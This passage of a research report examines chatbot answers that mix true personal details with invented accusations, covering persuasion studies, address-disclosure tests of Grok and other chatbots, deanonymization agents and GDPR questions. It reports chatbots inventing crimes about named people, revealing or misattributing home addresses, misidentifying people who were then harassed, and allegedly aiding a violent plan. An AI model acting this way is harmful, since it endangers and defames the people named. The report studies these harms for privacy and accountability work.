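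The most direct test would be to ask the August 2024 model the same question hundreds of times, in new conversations and without browsing, and to do the same with invented Norwegian names. If Trondheim appeared in 60 of 100 answers about Holmen but in only 5 of 100 about the invented men, chance would be a poor explanation. If it appeared in 5 of 100 for both, the results would be no evidence that the model remembered his town. The investigators should count mentions of three sons separately. Only OpenAI can run this test, and only if it has kept the old model.

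Other people who find such an answer can collect some of this evidence while the model is still available. Staufer and colleagues recommend that auditing tools compare results with several generic baselines and save the prompts, the model and its version, the times and the number of attempts, almost none of which appears in a screenshot of one answer.

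## Do true details make a false claim more believable?

Anyone who knows that Holmen comes from Trondheim can see that ChatGPT got his home town right, whether it remembered the town or guessed it. Holmen feared that people would then believe the rest of the answer. If he is right, a reader who sees the same accusation in two answers will find it more believable in the one whose checkable details are correct. That specific answers are more persuasive than vague ones is a separate claim, which could be true even if all the specifics were wrong.

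### Why the inference seems reasonable

Suppose someone receives an anonymous letter about a neighbour and thinks there is a 30% chance that the writer is informed about him. An informed writer would get each detail of the neighbour's life right 95% of the time, and a writer who was making things up would do so 20% of the time. All three details in the letter are correct.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds that the writer is informed by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for each correct detail:

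(0.30/0.70) × 4.75³ ≈ 46

Odds of 46 to 1 equal a probability of about 98%. A single wrong detail multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.80, which cuts them to one-sixteenth of their previous value.

| What the reader has checked | Chance that the writer is informed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% |
| One correct detail | 67% |
| Two correct details | 91% |
| Three correct details | 98% |
| Two correct details and one wrong one | 38% |

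The letter also accuses the neighbour of fraud. If accusations from informed writers are true 90% of the time and invented ones 1% of the time, a reader who confirms the three details is right to raise their estimate of the chance that he committed fraud from 28% to 88%.

### Where it goes wrong with a chatbot

The calculation works because an informed writer is more likely to get both the details and the accusation right. But a language model can produce a man's town from its training data and a crime by guesswork in the same sentence.

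To judge a chatbot's accusation, a reader needs to know how much more often correct details accompany true accusations than false ones. If a model gets the three details right in 60% of its answers whether the accusation is true or false, the details are no evidence either way, and the chance of fraud should stay at 28%. If it gets them right in 60% of answers with true accusations and 40% of answers with false ones, the chance should rise to about 36%, far short of 88%. Some connection between correct details and true accusations is plausible, since a chatbot with web search may take a man's biography and his conviction from the same news report. But it may also take them from reports about two different men, as seems to have happened with MacIsaac.

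The calculation also treats the three details as separate pieces of evidence. But a model may have learned a runner's town, club and age group from a single page of race results, in which case the three together count for little more than one detail. The chance that the source is informed would then be closer to 67% than 98%. A detail that the user typed into the question is no evidence that the source is informed.

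People may hesitate when they move from what they know to what they suspect. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that chatbots seldom signal doubt in this way, because the people who rate their answers during training prefer confident ones. His example is a model that is only 60% confident about when the steam engine was invented but states a date without qualification. DeVilling offers an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the answer about Holmen, which stated the false murder claims as plainly as the name of his real town.

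### Details that fit a story

An added detail can make a claim seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an imaginary woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second option, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The second option can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

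They then tried several ways of getting people to notice the mistake.

| Version of the test | Participants | Share who made the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 students | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for an imagined $10 | 60 students | 56% |
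| Rate each statement, after taking several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

Expertise in the subject didn't help much. When Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians similar problems about patients' symptoms, an average of 91% made the error.

Critics objected that people might understand "and" or "probable" differently from a logician. Wong, Cheng, Feldman and colleagues tested the objection about "and" in a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants. They found the effect again for Linda and no support for ambiguity as the explanation. The effect did not appear for a second character, James, so it may depend heavily on the example. Rewarding correct answers helps a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found an odds ratio of 1.40 for answering correctly with a reward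 compared with without one. If half of a group would answer correctly without a reward, about 58% would with one.

These experiments don't quite test the claim about mixed answers. Nobody told the students that Linda was a feminist, and they found it plausible because it fitted her description. But a reader who already knows that Holmen comes from Trondheim makes no logical error by finding "a murderer from Trondheim" just as probable as "a murderer". The results suggest that a detail persuades people when it fits the story, whether or not they have confirmed it. If so, the details about Holmen's sons should have made the story of a family killing more convincing than his home town did, and a correct phone number should have added almost nothing.

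### Trivial details in court

Jurors, like a chatbot's readers, have to decide whether to believe an accusation about an event they did not see. In 1989 Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus had college students read a summary of a criminal case in which two eyewitnesses disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. In one version, the defence's witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In a more detailed version, the witness recalled a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi, though the products had no bearing on the culprit's identity.

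Bell reports in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* that when the prosecution's witness admitted she couldn't remember the items, 47% of the students who read the vague version voted to convict, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed one. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect on judgements of guilt. The students seem to have used the detail to compare the witnesses' memories, and they thought the witness who gave it had a better memory for the culprit's face.

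People might make a similar inference about a chatbot, that a system with information about someone's children probably also has information about his criminal record. This inference isn't reliable even for human witnesses. Bell cites a 1981 experiment by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than those who didn't.

The effect is also uncertain. Bell and Loftus found it in another experiment, in which the prosecution's witness gave the details. But in four studies published in 1994, Bell and Jones found no significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty. The jurors in these experiments could not check the details, so the results concern detailed testimony rather than testimony the jurors knew to be correct.

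The order of the details may matter too. In *The dark side of easy questions*, Lewandowsky describes research by Michael and Garry in which witnesses answered the same questions in different orders. Jurors had considerably more confidence in a witness who began with confident answers than in one who began hesitantly. Lewandowsky suggests that this may be why witnesses in courtroom dramas often give their name and address first. Chatbot biographies often follow a similar order, giving a person's birthplace and profession before anything controversial.

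### How far people trust AI answers

Evidence is mixed on whether people trust a claim more because it comes from an AI system. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, studied this with a game played for money. According to the team's 2023 outline, *Overtrust in Algorithms*, one player either keeps a sum or sends all of it to a second player. If sent, the sum triples, and the second player either keeps everything or returns half. In one round, the first player receives advice based on the second player's past decisions, and the researchers say it comes from either an AI system or an expert.

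Klingbeil and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on advice simply because they thought an AI had generated it. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own judgement, which often left them and others worse off. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026) used a simplified version of Klingbeil's game and found no difference between advice labelled as ChatGPT's and as another participant's. This bachelor's thesis is weak evidence against the original result because it had 71 participants when its own calculation called for at least 104, nearly all of them were aged 18 to 24, and it compared ChatGPT with another player instead of an expert.

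An AI label can also reduce trust. Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People who thought AI had written an answer trusted it less, on average, than people who saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. McGrath, Cooper and Duenser (2024, *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than …*) asked general knowledge questions and found that people trusted a language model's answers no more than they trusted snippets of text sourced by AI. Irlenbusch (*Human Trust in AI*) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that people sometimes ignore useful AI systems and sometimes rely on poor ones.

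The content of the answer may matter more than the label. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had ChatGPT answer 54 general questions truthfully and then write two false versions of each answer. The first added a subtle falsehood to the true answer, and the second added a glaring one. For example, one subtle version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue", while the glaring version changed it to neon green and mentioned a secret kept by space agencies. The 419 participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

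| Type of answer | Average rating | Share of ratings that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3.99 | 72% |
| Subtle falsehood | 3.21 | 29% |
| Glaring falsehood | 2.43 | 53% |

The experiment can't show whether the surrounding true details made the subtle falsehoods more believable, because those falsehoods were also less outlandish. An invented double murder isn't subtle, so the rating for glaring falsehoods may be the better guide to Holmen's case. An invented tax offence in an otherwise accurate biography would be closer to the subtle kind.

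Reasons can also make false statements more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,190 people rated 20 statements, read an AI system's feedback and could then change their ratings. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could increase belief in falsehoods. The answer about Holmen included a date, a pond and a prison sentence, which could make the story seem like a news report, though it didn't explain how the chatbot had learned of the murders.

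### Warnings and cited sources

Half the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment saw a warning modelled on ChatGPT's own, which said that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The warning lowered the average rating of glaring falsehoods from 2.56 to 2.30 and of subtle ones from 3.29 to 3.13, which is still slightly above the midpoint of the scale. It did not significantly change the ratings of true answers, or make people significantly less likely to share false ones.

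A general warning may work less well on a mixed answer, because it doesn't show which sentence is wrong. A reader who checks the town and finds it correct might decide the warning doesn't apply. A more specific warning could mark the doubtful sentences. Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting that showed how certain the AI was about different passages, and found that it reduced trust. Trust fell even when the highlighting marked some passages as highly certain, though it fell less than when only uncertain passages were marked.

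References, by contrast, increased trust and willingness to share, and Li and Aral found no difference between valid references and invented or broken ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with no, one or five citations. Citations again increased trust, even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps partly because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

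A mixed answer can also cite a real source for the part that is true. If a link leads to a page that confirms someone's profession, a hurried reader may stop checking there and not notice that the page mentions no crime. The Canadian privacy regulators have likewise warned that mixing truth and error encourages people to rely too much on the answers.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that varies the true personal details in an AI answer while keeping the accusation the same. Researchers could run one without defaming anyone by inventing a person and giving participants a short profile with his town, job and number of children. Each participant would then read a chatbot's answer containing the same accusation, in one of four versions:

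- no personal details;
- details that match the profile;
- details that contradict it;
- details on matters the profile doesn't cover.

Comparing the matching details with the uncovered ones would show whether correct details persuade readers more than details that are only specific. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in belief from 30% to 40% would take about 360 readers per version. Until somebody runs this comparison, the idea that true details make a false claim more believable rests on experiments about bank tellers, store items and general-knowledge questions.

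### Reasons a reader might resist

People are reluctant to accept some accusations from a machine. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and hospital stays were truthful, and showed them a supposed AI lie detector's verdict alongside each one. On a 100-point scale, people rated accounts the AI called lies an average of 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI did, but rated accounts it called truthful only 5 points closer to "lie". People's ratings departed further from the AI's when its accusations were more confident.

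Part of this may reflect people's general assumption that others are honest, rather than resistance to the AI. Because of that assumption, even participants who ignored the lie detector would have disagreed more with its accusations than with its other verdicts. The participants did use the detector to some extent, since those with an accurate one distinguished lies from truth much better than those with a poor one. They could also read the accused person's own account, which someone reading a chatbot's answer usually can't.

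A wrong detail can show a reader that an answer is unreliable, as the table for the anonymous letter suggests. Copilot gave two different ages for Bernklau, so at least one was wrong. A colleague who knew his age could have noticed, but a stranger would not have. Knowing that chatbots make errors should also help, though Nahar and colleagues' participants most often said they had judged answers false because the claims were unverifiable. Readers may be less suspicious of an answer with several details they can verify.

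### Friends, strangers, employers and software

True details can only add credibility if the reader is able to confirm them but can't rule out the accusation.

| Reader | Can they confirm the details? | Can they rule out the accusation? | Likely effect of true details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close friend | Yes, from memory | Often | Small |
| Stranger | Only by searching | Only by searching | Small, unless they search; specific details may persuade even if wrong |
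| Employer | Yes, from the job application | Often not | Probably the largest |
| Automated screening system | Yes, by comparing records | Only if its designers built in a check | Could link the accusation to the right applicant |

A friend of Holmen's would know that his sons were alive, and no number of correct details would convince them otherwise. A newer acquaintance might know his town and family but nothing about what he did 20 years ago. That person would find an invented conviction from that period harder to dismiss than an invented recent murder.

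Strangers can check an accusation by searching for it, but this works better for some accusations than others. The murder of two children would leave years of news coverage, so finding none is strong evidence that it never happened. A complaint of harassment at work might leave no public trace even if it were true, so finding nothing would prove little.

An employer can easily check what a chatbot says about a candidate's town, education and previous jobs against the job application. But if the employer pasted the application into the chatbot, the matches aren't evidence that the answer is accurate, because the model could have copied those details. The accusation can also do harm even if the employer doesn't believe it. If two candidates are equally good, a 5% suspicion that one committed fraud is enough reason to choose the other.

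Correct details could affect a screening program's decision, even though software doesn't find anything believable. A program might match a record to an applicant by name, town and year of birth, then count any crime in the record against them. If the record came from a chatbot answer that mixed true details with a false accusation, the true details would produce the match and the program would count the accusation against the applicant. This case is hypothetical, but Magnussen and Böhme warn that other AI systems can take up false information generated by AI and spread it further. They also mention an older form of the problem, in which inaccurate data in a credit report lowers someone's credit score.

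## When do these answers put people in physical danger?

Someone who believes a false accusation can harm the accused person from a distance, by rejecting their job application or cancelling their concert. To attack them physically, someone needs a motive and has to know who they are and where to find them. The accusation can provide the motive, a name with a few matching details can identify the target, and an address can give the location.

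A single answer seldom supplies all three. The answer about Holmen, for instance, had no street address. Readers of the overview about MacIsaac didn't need his address, because a touring musician advertises where he will be. Copilot's answers about Bernklau did supply all three.

An answer that supplies only one of the three can still be dangerous if the reader has the rest. A violent man looking for his former wife needs only her current address. A reader enraged by an accusation may find the address elsewhere. The motive can also be a different kind of false belief. Journalists at the technology news site Futurism told Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, that a celebrity was their girlfriend. Its replies affirmed this, and when they asked how to surprise her in person, it gave them map links to hotels where she appeared to be staying.

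### Asking Grok for home addresses

In December 2025 Futurism tested how readily the free web version of Grok would reveal where private people live. The journalists entered 33 names, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports these results:

| What the answer contained | Queries, out of 33 |
| --- | --- |
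| The person's current home address | 10 |
| A former home address | 7 |
| The person's work address | 4 |
| Addresses or other details of different people | About 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

The rows add up to 34, so at least one answer belongs in more than one row. For example, Grok twice offered a choice between two lists of people with their contact details, and one list included the right person's current address.

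The journalists asked only for addresses, but Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. One answer named several of a person's children. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests and cited privacy. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions.

With only 33 names, the test gives a rough idea of the rate at best. Even if Futurism had picked the names at random, ten current addresses would be consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 47%. The article describes the people as everyday Americans, and the rate could differ in countries where fewer addresses are online. The test also measured only exposure; Futurism didn't ask Grok whether these people had committed crimes, and the article doesn't mention anyone coming to harm.

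### Tests since then

*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a similar test of four other chatbots in January 2026. Sherman, a scholar at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, asked whether they could provide someone's home address. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all declined. This test was easier to pass than Futurism's because his question didn't name anyone. When he then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look, ChatGPT described kinds of sources in general terms, while Gemini recommended particular websites.

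In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Gizmodo journalist Novak (2026) describes asking five chatbots for his own phone number that May. His results were almost the opposite of Futurism's. Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok refused, and Grok did so repeatedly, even when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death. ChatGPT gave him a real but outdated phone number and address, apparently from a PDF of a records request he made in 2016.

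xAI and OpenAI may have changed their products between the two tests, or the outcome may depend on whose details the user wants. Grok recognised that Novak was asking for his own number, for instance. A test on one journalist can't distinguish these explanations. A larger study may come from the University of Washington, where researchers are investigating how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab. Most of these companies have released newer models since, and there appears to be no comparable published test of them.

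### When the address belongs to somebody else

The dozen answers about different people may be the most worrying part of Futurism's results. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses Anna Berg of abusing a child, and an angry reader asks where she lives. If the chatbot gives the address of another Anna Berg, he will turn up without warning at the home of a woman nobody has accused. He may not believe her if she says he has the wrong person, since a guilty woman would say the same.

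An old address creates the same risk for whoever lives there now, even if their name is nothing like the accused person's. The accused person may be safer because the address is out of date.

Grok may have exposed a stranger in this way in November 2025. Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photograph of his vandalised front lawn on X, and a user asked Grok where it was. Grok replied in public with a street address. In *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*, Wilkins found that the house at that address looked the same on Google Street View as in the photograph, but notes that if the match was wrong, Grok had published a random household's address. According to X, more than 1.3 million people had seen the post.

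People act on wrong contact details. Novak cites a report in *MIT Technology Review* about a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number for himself in California, it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles. The calls to the developer were a nuisance, but calls from people who believed they had found a child abuser would be far more frightening.

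Greater accuracy would not remove the danger, because a chatbot that gets more addresses right sends fewer people to bystanders' homes but more to the homes of the people they are looking for.

### Data brokers and the web

Grok can search the web, so it can reveal an address it hasn't memorised. Sherman points out that at least some of the home addresses in Futurism's screenshots were credited to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. People-search brokers copy public records, link them to named people and sell the results online, often for a few dollars or less.

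A model can find much more with web search. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, had various AI systems profile 30 consenting computer scientists, starting with each person's name and employer. People then checked every fact. The last column of the table multiplies the average number of facts by the error rate.

| System | Facts per person | Accurate | Roughly how many were false or not clearly about that person |
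| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without web search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 7.6 | 71% | 2 |
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and reasoning | 16.9 | 4% | 16 |
| The researchers' own tool, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 7 |
| The researchers' own tool, using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 21 |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 0 |

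The tool's profiles are the most revealing, and they also contain more errors than most of the others, but only because they are so long. A profile with 89 correct facts and 7 wrong ones would look well researched, and a reader who checked a few facts would probably find them correct. Chen and colleagues counted errors of every kind, so the table doesn't show whether any were accusations.

Academics are favourable subjects for a search because they publish a great deal about their work and careers. The models tested are older than those now in use. Qwen3 Coder, a Chinese model, refused 97% of the requests without web search and none with it.

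### Wasn't the information public already?

One could object that a chatbot can only find an address that somebody has already published. Novak recalls that American cities used to deliver a book of residents' names, addresses and phone numbers to every home, and that people considered this normal.

Sherman replies that how hard a record is to find matters as much as whether it is public. Getting someone's address from a paper file meant knowing roughly where they lived, visiting a government office and perhaps waiting. A data broker's customer needs only a name and sometimes an approximate age, and can be anywhere in the country. Chatbots reduce the effort further. Dupré writes that brokers' sites are crowded and hard to use, but Grok seemed to compare the brokers' records efficiently with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

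Chen and colleagues found that human experts took about 18 minutes to find 15 facts about a person, while the researchers' tool, using GPT-4o, found about 70 in 5 minutes. They report a cost of less than $3 per person. They also describe cases in which AI services still displayed people's phone numbers after the original posts had gone and the numbers were no longer public in the ordinary sense. In their survey of 60 people, respondents considered a profile combined from many sources more invasive than the separate facts, but disagreed about whether investigating public information was an invasion of privacy.

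The objection is strongest for a determined attacker. Sherman says violent people have used data brokers for decades to stalk, assault and even murder their victims, and he accepts that an ordinary search engine could lead them to the same sites. Removing addresses from chatbots would probably delay such a person by minutes. It might do more to stop someone who acts on impulse. A reader who has just learned of a supposed crime can ask for the accused person's address in the next message, while still angry. Some would presumably give up if they had to search for it themselves, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

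But the objection doesn't apply to the false part of a mixed answer, because an invented crime was never public. It also doesn't apply when a chatbot attaches a real address to the wrong person. And phone books listed addresses without also giving readers a reason to go to them.

### Inferring traits and naming anonymous people

Models can also work out facts that nobody has published. Since 2023, several studies have shown that they can infer personal traits from ordinary posts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a blogger complains about a junction on their commute and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these and similar clues, a model could infer that the blogger was a woman in Melbourne between 45 and 50.

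With enough clues, a model may be able to identify who wrote an anonymous post. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities. The researchers removed the identifying information and had an AI agent with web access try to recover the names. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. In two smaller tests with Reddit users, between 10% and 28% of the names it gave were wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

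If somebody used such an agent on 10,000 similar accounts, it would name about 6,700 people correctly and, at an error rate of 25 in 338, about 740 incorrectly.

The agent might get a larger share of names wrong for accounts that are truly anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their names are easier to identify than most. They expect the agent to identify a smaller share of ordinary users, but see no reason for it to make more wrong guesses. If it correctly identified only 10% of ordinary users and still gave a wrong name for 7.4% of them, the rate in the Hacker News test, about 43% of the names it produced would be wrong.

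When an agent names the wrong person, the match will also tend to look plausible, because the agent chooses somebody whose city, job or interests fit the clues. Its answer may then combine true details about that person with the false claim that they wrote the posts. If the posts contain threats or abuse, that false claim is a serious accusation.

### Has anyone been hurt?

Grok has misidentified people after events that caused public anger. In July 2025 it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the account appeared to have nothing to do with the woman, and that the video the screenshot came from seems to have been online as early as 2021. After an immigration officer shot and killed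 Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok to show the masked officer's face. According to the AI Incident Database, Grok invented a face, which spread along with a false name and allegedly led to the harassment of at least two uninvolved men.

The most serious documented consequences come from a British case. In December 2025, police arrested Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student who had just been stabbed, because his killer falsely claimed to be the victim of a racist attack. Grok later named Christi Hill as one of the officers in footage of the arrest. She had served in the same force, Hampshire Constabulary, but had left in April 2024. According to the fact-checking charity Full Fact, photographs of her that circulated with the claim seem to come from old articles about a nomination for a police bravery award.

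Hill received online abuse, and the police moved her to a safe location, according to Q Radio's *Ex police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest*. The Home Secretary said that a wrongly identified male officer had also relocated to protect himself and his family. In Full Fact's *'It escalated to a quite horrendous point'*, Hill described an "onslaught of thousands of people" who misidentified her. It is hard to separate the effect of Grok's answer from that of all their posts. But the case shows that a false accusation and a name can be enough to drive someone from home, even if the chatbot doesn't supply an address.

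No published case appears to describe an assault or a stalking campaign that investigators have traced to a mixed answer. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* is an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI to classify news reports. It treats the address disclosures as a violation of rights that has already happened and does not list physical injury among the harms.

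Some other cases involve violence or preparations for it, but differ in important ways. Another entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026), describes a man in Northern Ireland who armed himself after long conversations with Grok convinced him he was in danger. The threats were imaginary, and the entry doesn't mention an attack on anyone. In North Carolina, James Gates is suing OpenAI over what he says was his wife's plan to kill him. Gates alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her delusion that he was abusive and then helped her with the plan, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police. If the allegations are true, false claims about a real person contributed to a plan for violence, but his wife already knew who he was and where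 he lived.

A link between an attack and a chatbot's answer could easily go unnoticed, because usually only the person who asked can see the answer. Investigators can sometimes recover it. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the FBI obtained a search warrant for a suspect's conversations with Grok in an American stalking case. The suspect had allegedly used Grok to make pornographic videos resembling a woman he knew, and had told a man's employer that the man was a child abuser, an accusation the suspect allegedly made up himself. If somebody attacked a person whom a chatbot had falsely accused, the police could seek similar records, but they would first have to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

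## Is an invented claim about a real person personal data?

The GDPR gives people in the EU and Norway rights over their personal data. If ChatGPT's false murder claim doesn't count as Holmen's personal data, he can't use those rights to have it corrected or deleted, and has to rely on other law, such as defamation.

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This definition does not require the information to be true. Article 5(1)(d) obliges organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data, and Article 16 gives people a right to have such data corrected. Neither rule would apply to anything if personal data had to be true.

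The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public comment, divide the definition of personal data into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable.

Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. The claim that Holmen murdered his sons relates to him through its content, because it describes something he supposedly did. The criminal record in the overview about MacIsaac belonged to another man, but it also related to MacIsaac through its effect, because a band council read it and cancelled his concert. Such a mix-up can therefore produce personal data about two people, accurate for one and false for the other.

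### Does it matter whether the text looks like fact or fiction?

In an October 2026 article, Jansen and Meyerdierks question whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data. They argue that the answer depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. They point out that a hallucination is new content generated by the model, not an error reproduced from the training data. Many users value models for this ability to generate new content.

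If a user asked for a crime story with a villain called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the story might contain the same sentences as the answer Holmen received, but the user would know it was made up. By this test, the story would presumably not be personal data, but the actual answer would be, because it read like a news summary and responded to a question about who he was.

The answer can change when the text leaves the conversation, because a screenshot that shows the story but not the request for it looks like a factual report. A sexual story about a colleague can also harm that person even when everyone knows it is fiction, and the EDPB's test of effect seems to cover such a story.

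The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), deals with fiction under the accuracy rule rather than the definition of personal data. Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, describes the ICO's example of a model that helps game designers develop storylines. The model can connect real people with fictional events without having to be accurate. The story could still be personal data, and if it is, the person in it could object to it or ask for its erasure. If fiction falls outside the definition, they have no GDPR rights over it.

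### How true details identify someone

The EDPB takes identifying a person to mean distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. A combination of details can identify someone even if each detail is common. The board gives the example of a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both.

Holmen's home town and three sons would not be enough to identify him, because by the earlier estimate those details fit about 1 in 900 Norwegian fathers. He is identifiable mostly by his rare name, but for a man with a common name, such details could decide whether an answer identifies him. True details could also matter under Jansen and Meyerdierks's test, because they make an answer look factual.

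A chatbot's answer can identify someone without naming them. If Copilot had written that a veteran court reporter in Tübingen was a child abuser, lawyers at the local court would probably have thought of Bernklau. The EDPB's guidelines take such readers into account, citing a case in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. Because the release was meant for journalists, the court had to consider what investigative journalists could find out, not just what the average reader could.

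The same text can therefore be anonymous for one reader and personal data for another. But if a company is likely to pass the information to people who may have realistic means of identifying the person, the guidelines treat it as personal data for the company too, even if the company doesn't know who the person is. Information counts as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero.

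### Do the model's weights contain personal data?

Even after a company deletes an answer, its model may produce it again. People's rights are therefore much broader if the model's weights also count as personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not contain personal data. As Christakis summarises its reasoning, a model breaks text into tokens and converts them into numbers that represent the relationships between them. Training turns the whole collection of text into general patterns, and the references to specific people disappear. The model then generates new output instead of retrieving stored text. The authority also discounted attacks that extract training data, because only lawful methods that don't take disproportionate effort count under the law, and an average user lacks the skill and time for an effective attack. On this view,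 people have no GDPR rights over the model itself, but they keep their rights over what a chatbot receives and writes.

Some critics replied that if a model outputs personal data, it must contain that data. Others feared that people would have no remedy for false outputs, but Christakis thinks these critics misread the Hamburg paper, which explicitly applies people's rights to outputs.

The EDPB took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Ireland's data protection authority had asked for the opinion to encourage a common approach across Europe, according to Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set or obtain it by asking the model questions. Otherwise the GDPR applies to the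 model, and authorities have to assess this case by case.

The extraction experiments count against Hamburg's general claim. Converting text into numbers doesn't remove the personal data in it if someone can recover the text, as with a compressed file. GPT-2 and ChatGPT both reproduced people's real contact details. Nasr and colleagues needed expertise to discover their attack on ChatGPT, but running it cost only $200. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people in supposedly anonymous data.

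Hamburg has a better case when a model's answer is only a guess. The board's guidelines discuss the statement "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might infer that a man called Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement is not, because it is about people in general. Similarly, a model that has learned that many Norwegians live in Trondheim might produce the correct guess that Holmen does. The answer would contain his personal data even though the weights held nothing about him.

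The board suggests separating the two situations by producing the data again without the person's records. If the same inference still works, it comes from knowledge of the wider population. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested mGPT on contact details from outside its training data, and their results suggested that most of the model's successes were not due to memorisation. The phone numbers that Al Sahili and colleagues extracted from their fine-tuned models are different, because knowledge of the general population would not reveal a particular person's number.

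In another example in the guidelines, an attacker infers one employee's salary correctly but can't tell whose they got right. The board doesn't count this as identification. Many details from chatbots are similarly uncertain.

The table applies this reasoning to the parts of a mixed answer, assuming that the answer appears factual and names an identifiable person.

| Part of the answer | Is it personal data in the output? | Is it personal data in the weights? |
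| --- | --- | --- |
| True detail the model memorised | Yes | Yes, if someone could realistically extract it |
| True detail the model guessed | Yes | Probably not |
| True detail from a web search or the user's messages | Yes | Not on this evidence alone |
| Invented accusation | Yes | Probably not, unless the training text contained it |

Holmen most wants the accusation removed, and it is probably the part of the output with the least basis in the model's weights. noyb found no news report linking him to a murder, so the model seems to have made up the story when he asked. The case would be harder if the model had accused him nearly every time it was asked about him, because the weights would reliably connect his name with murder even though no document did.

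A model as a whole can fail the EDPB's anonymity test even if it holds nothing about most people. The draft guidelines treat a dataset as anonymous only if identification is unlikely for everyone in it, and one successful identification is enough to show that it isn't anonymous. A model trained on much of the web is unlikely to meet that standard without strong protection against extraction.

### How accurate does a chatbot have to be?

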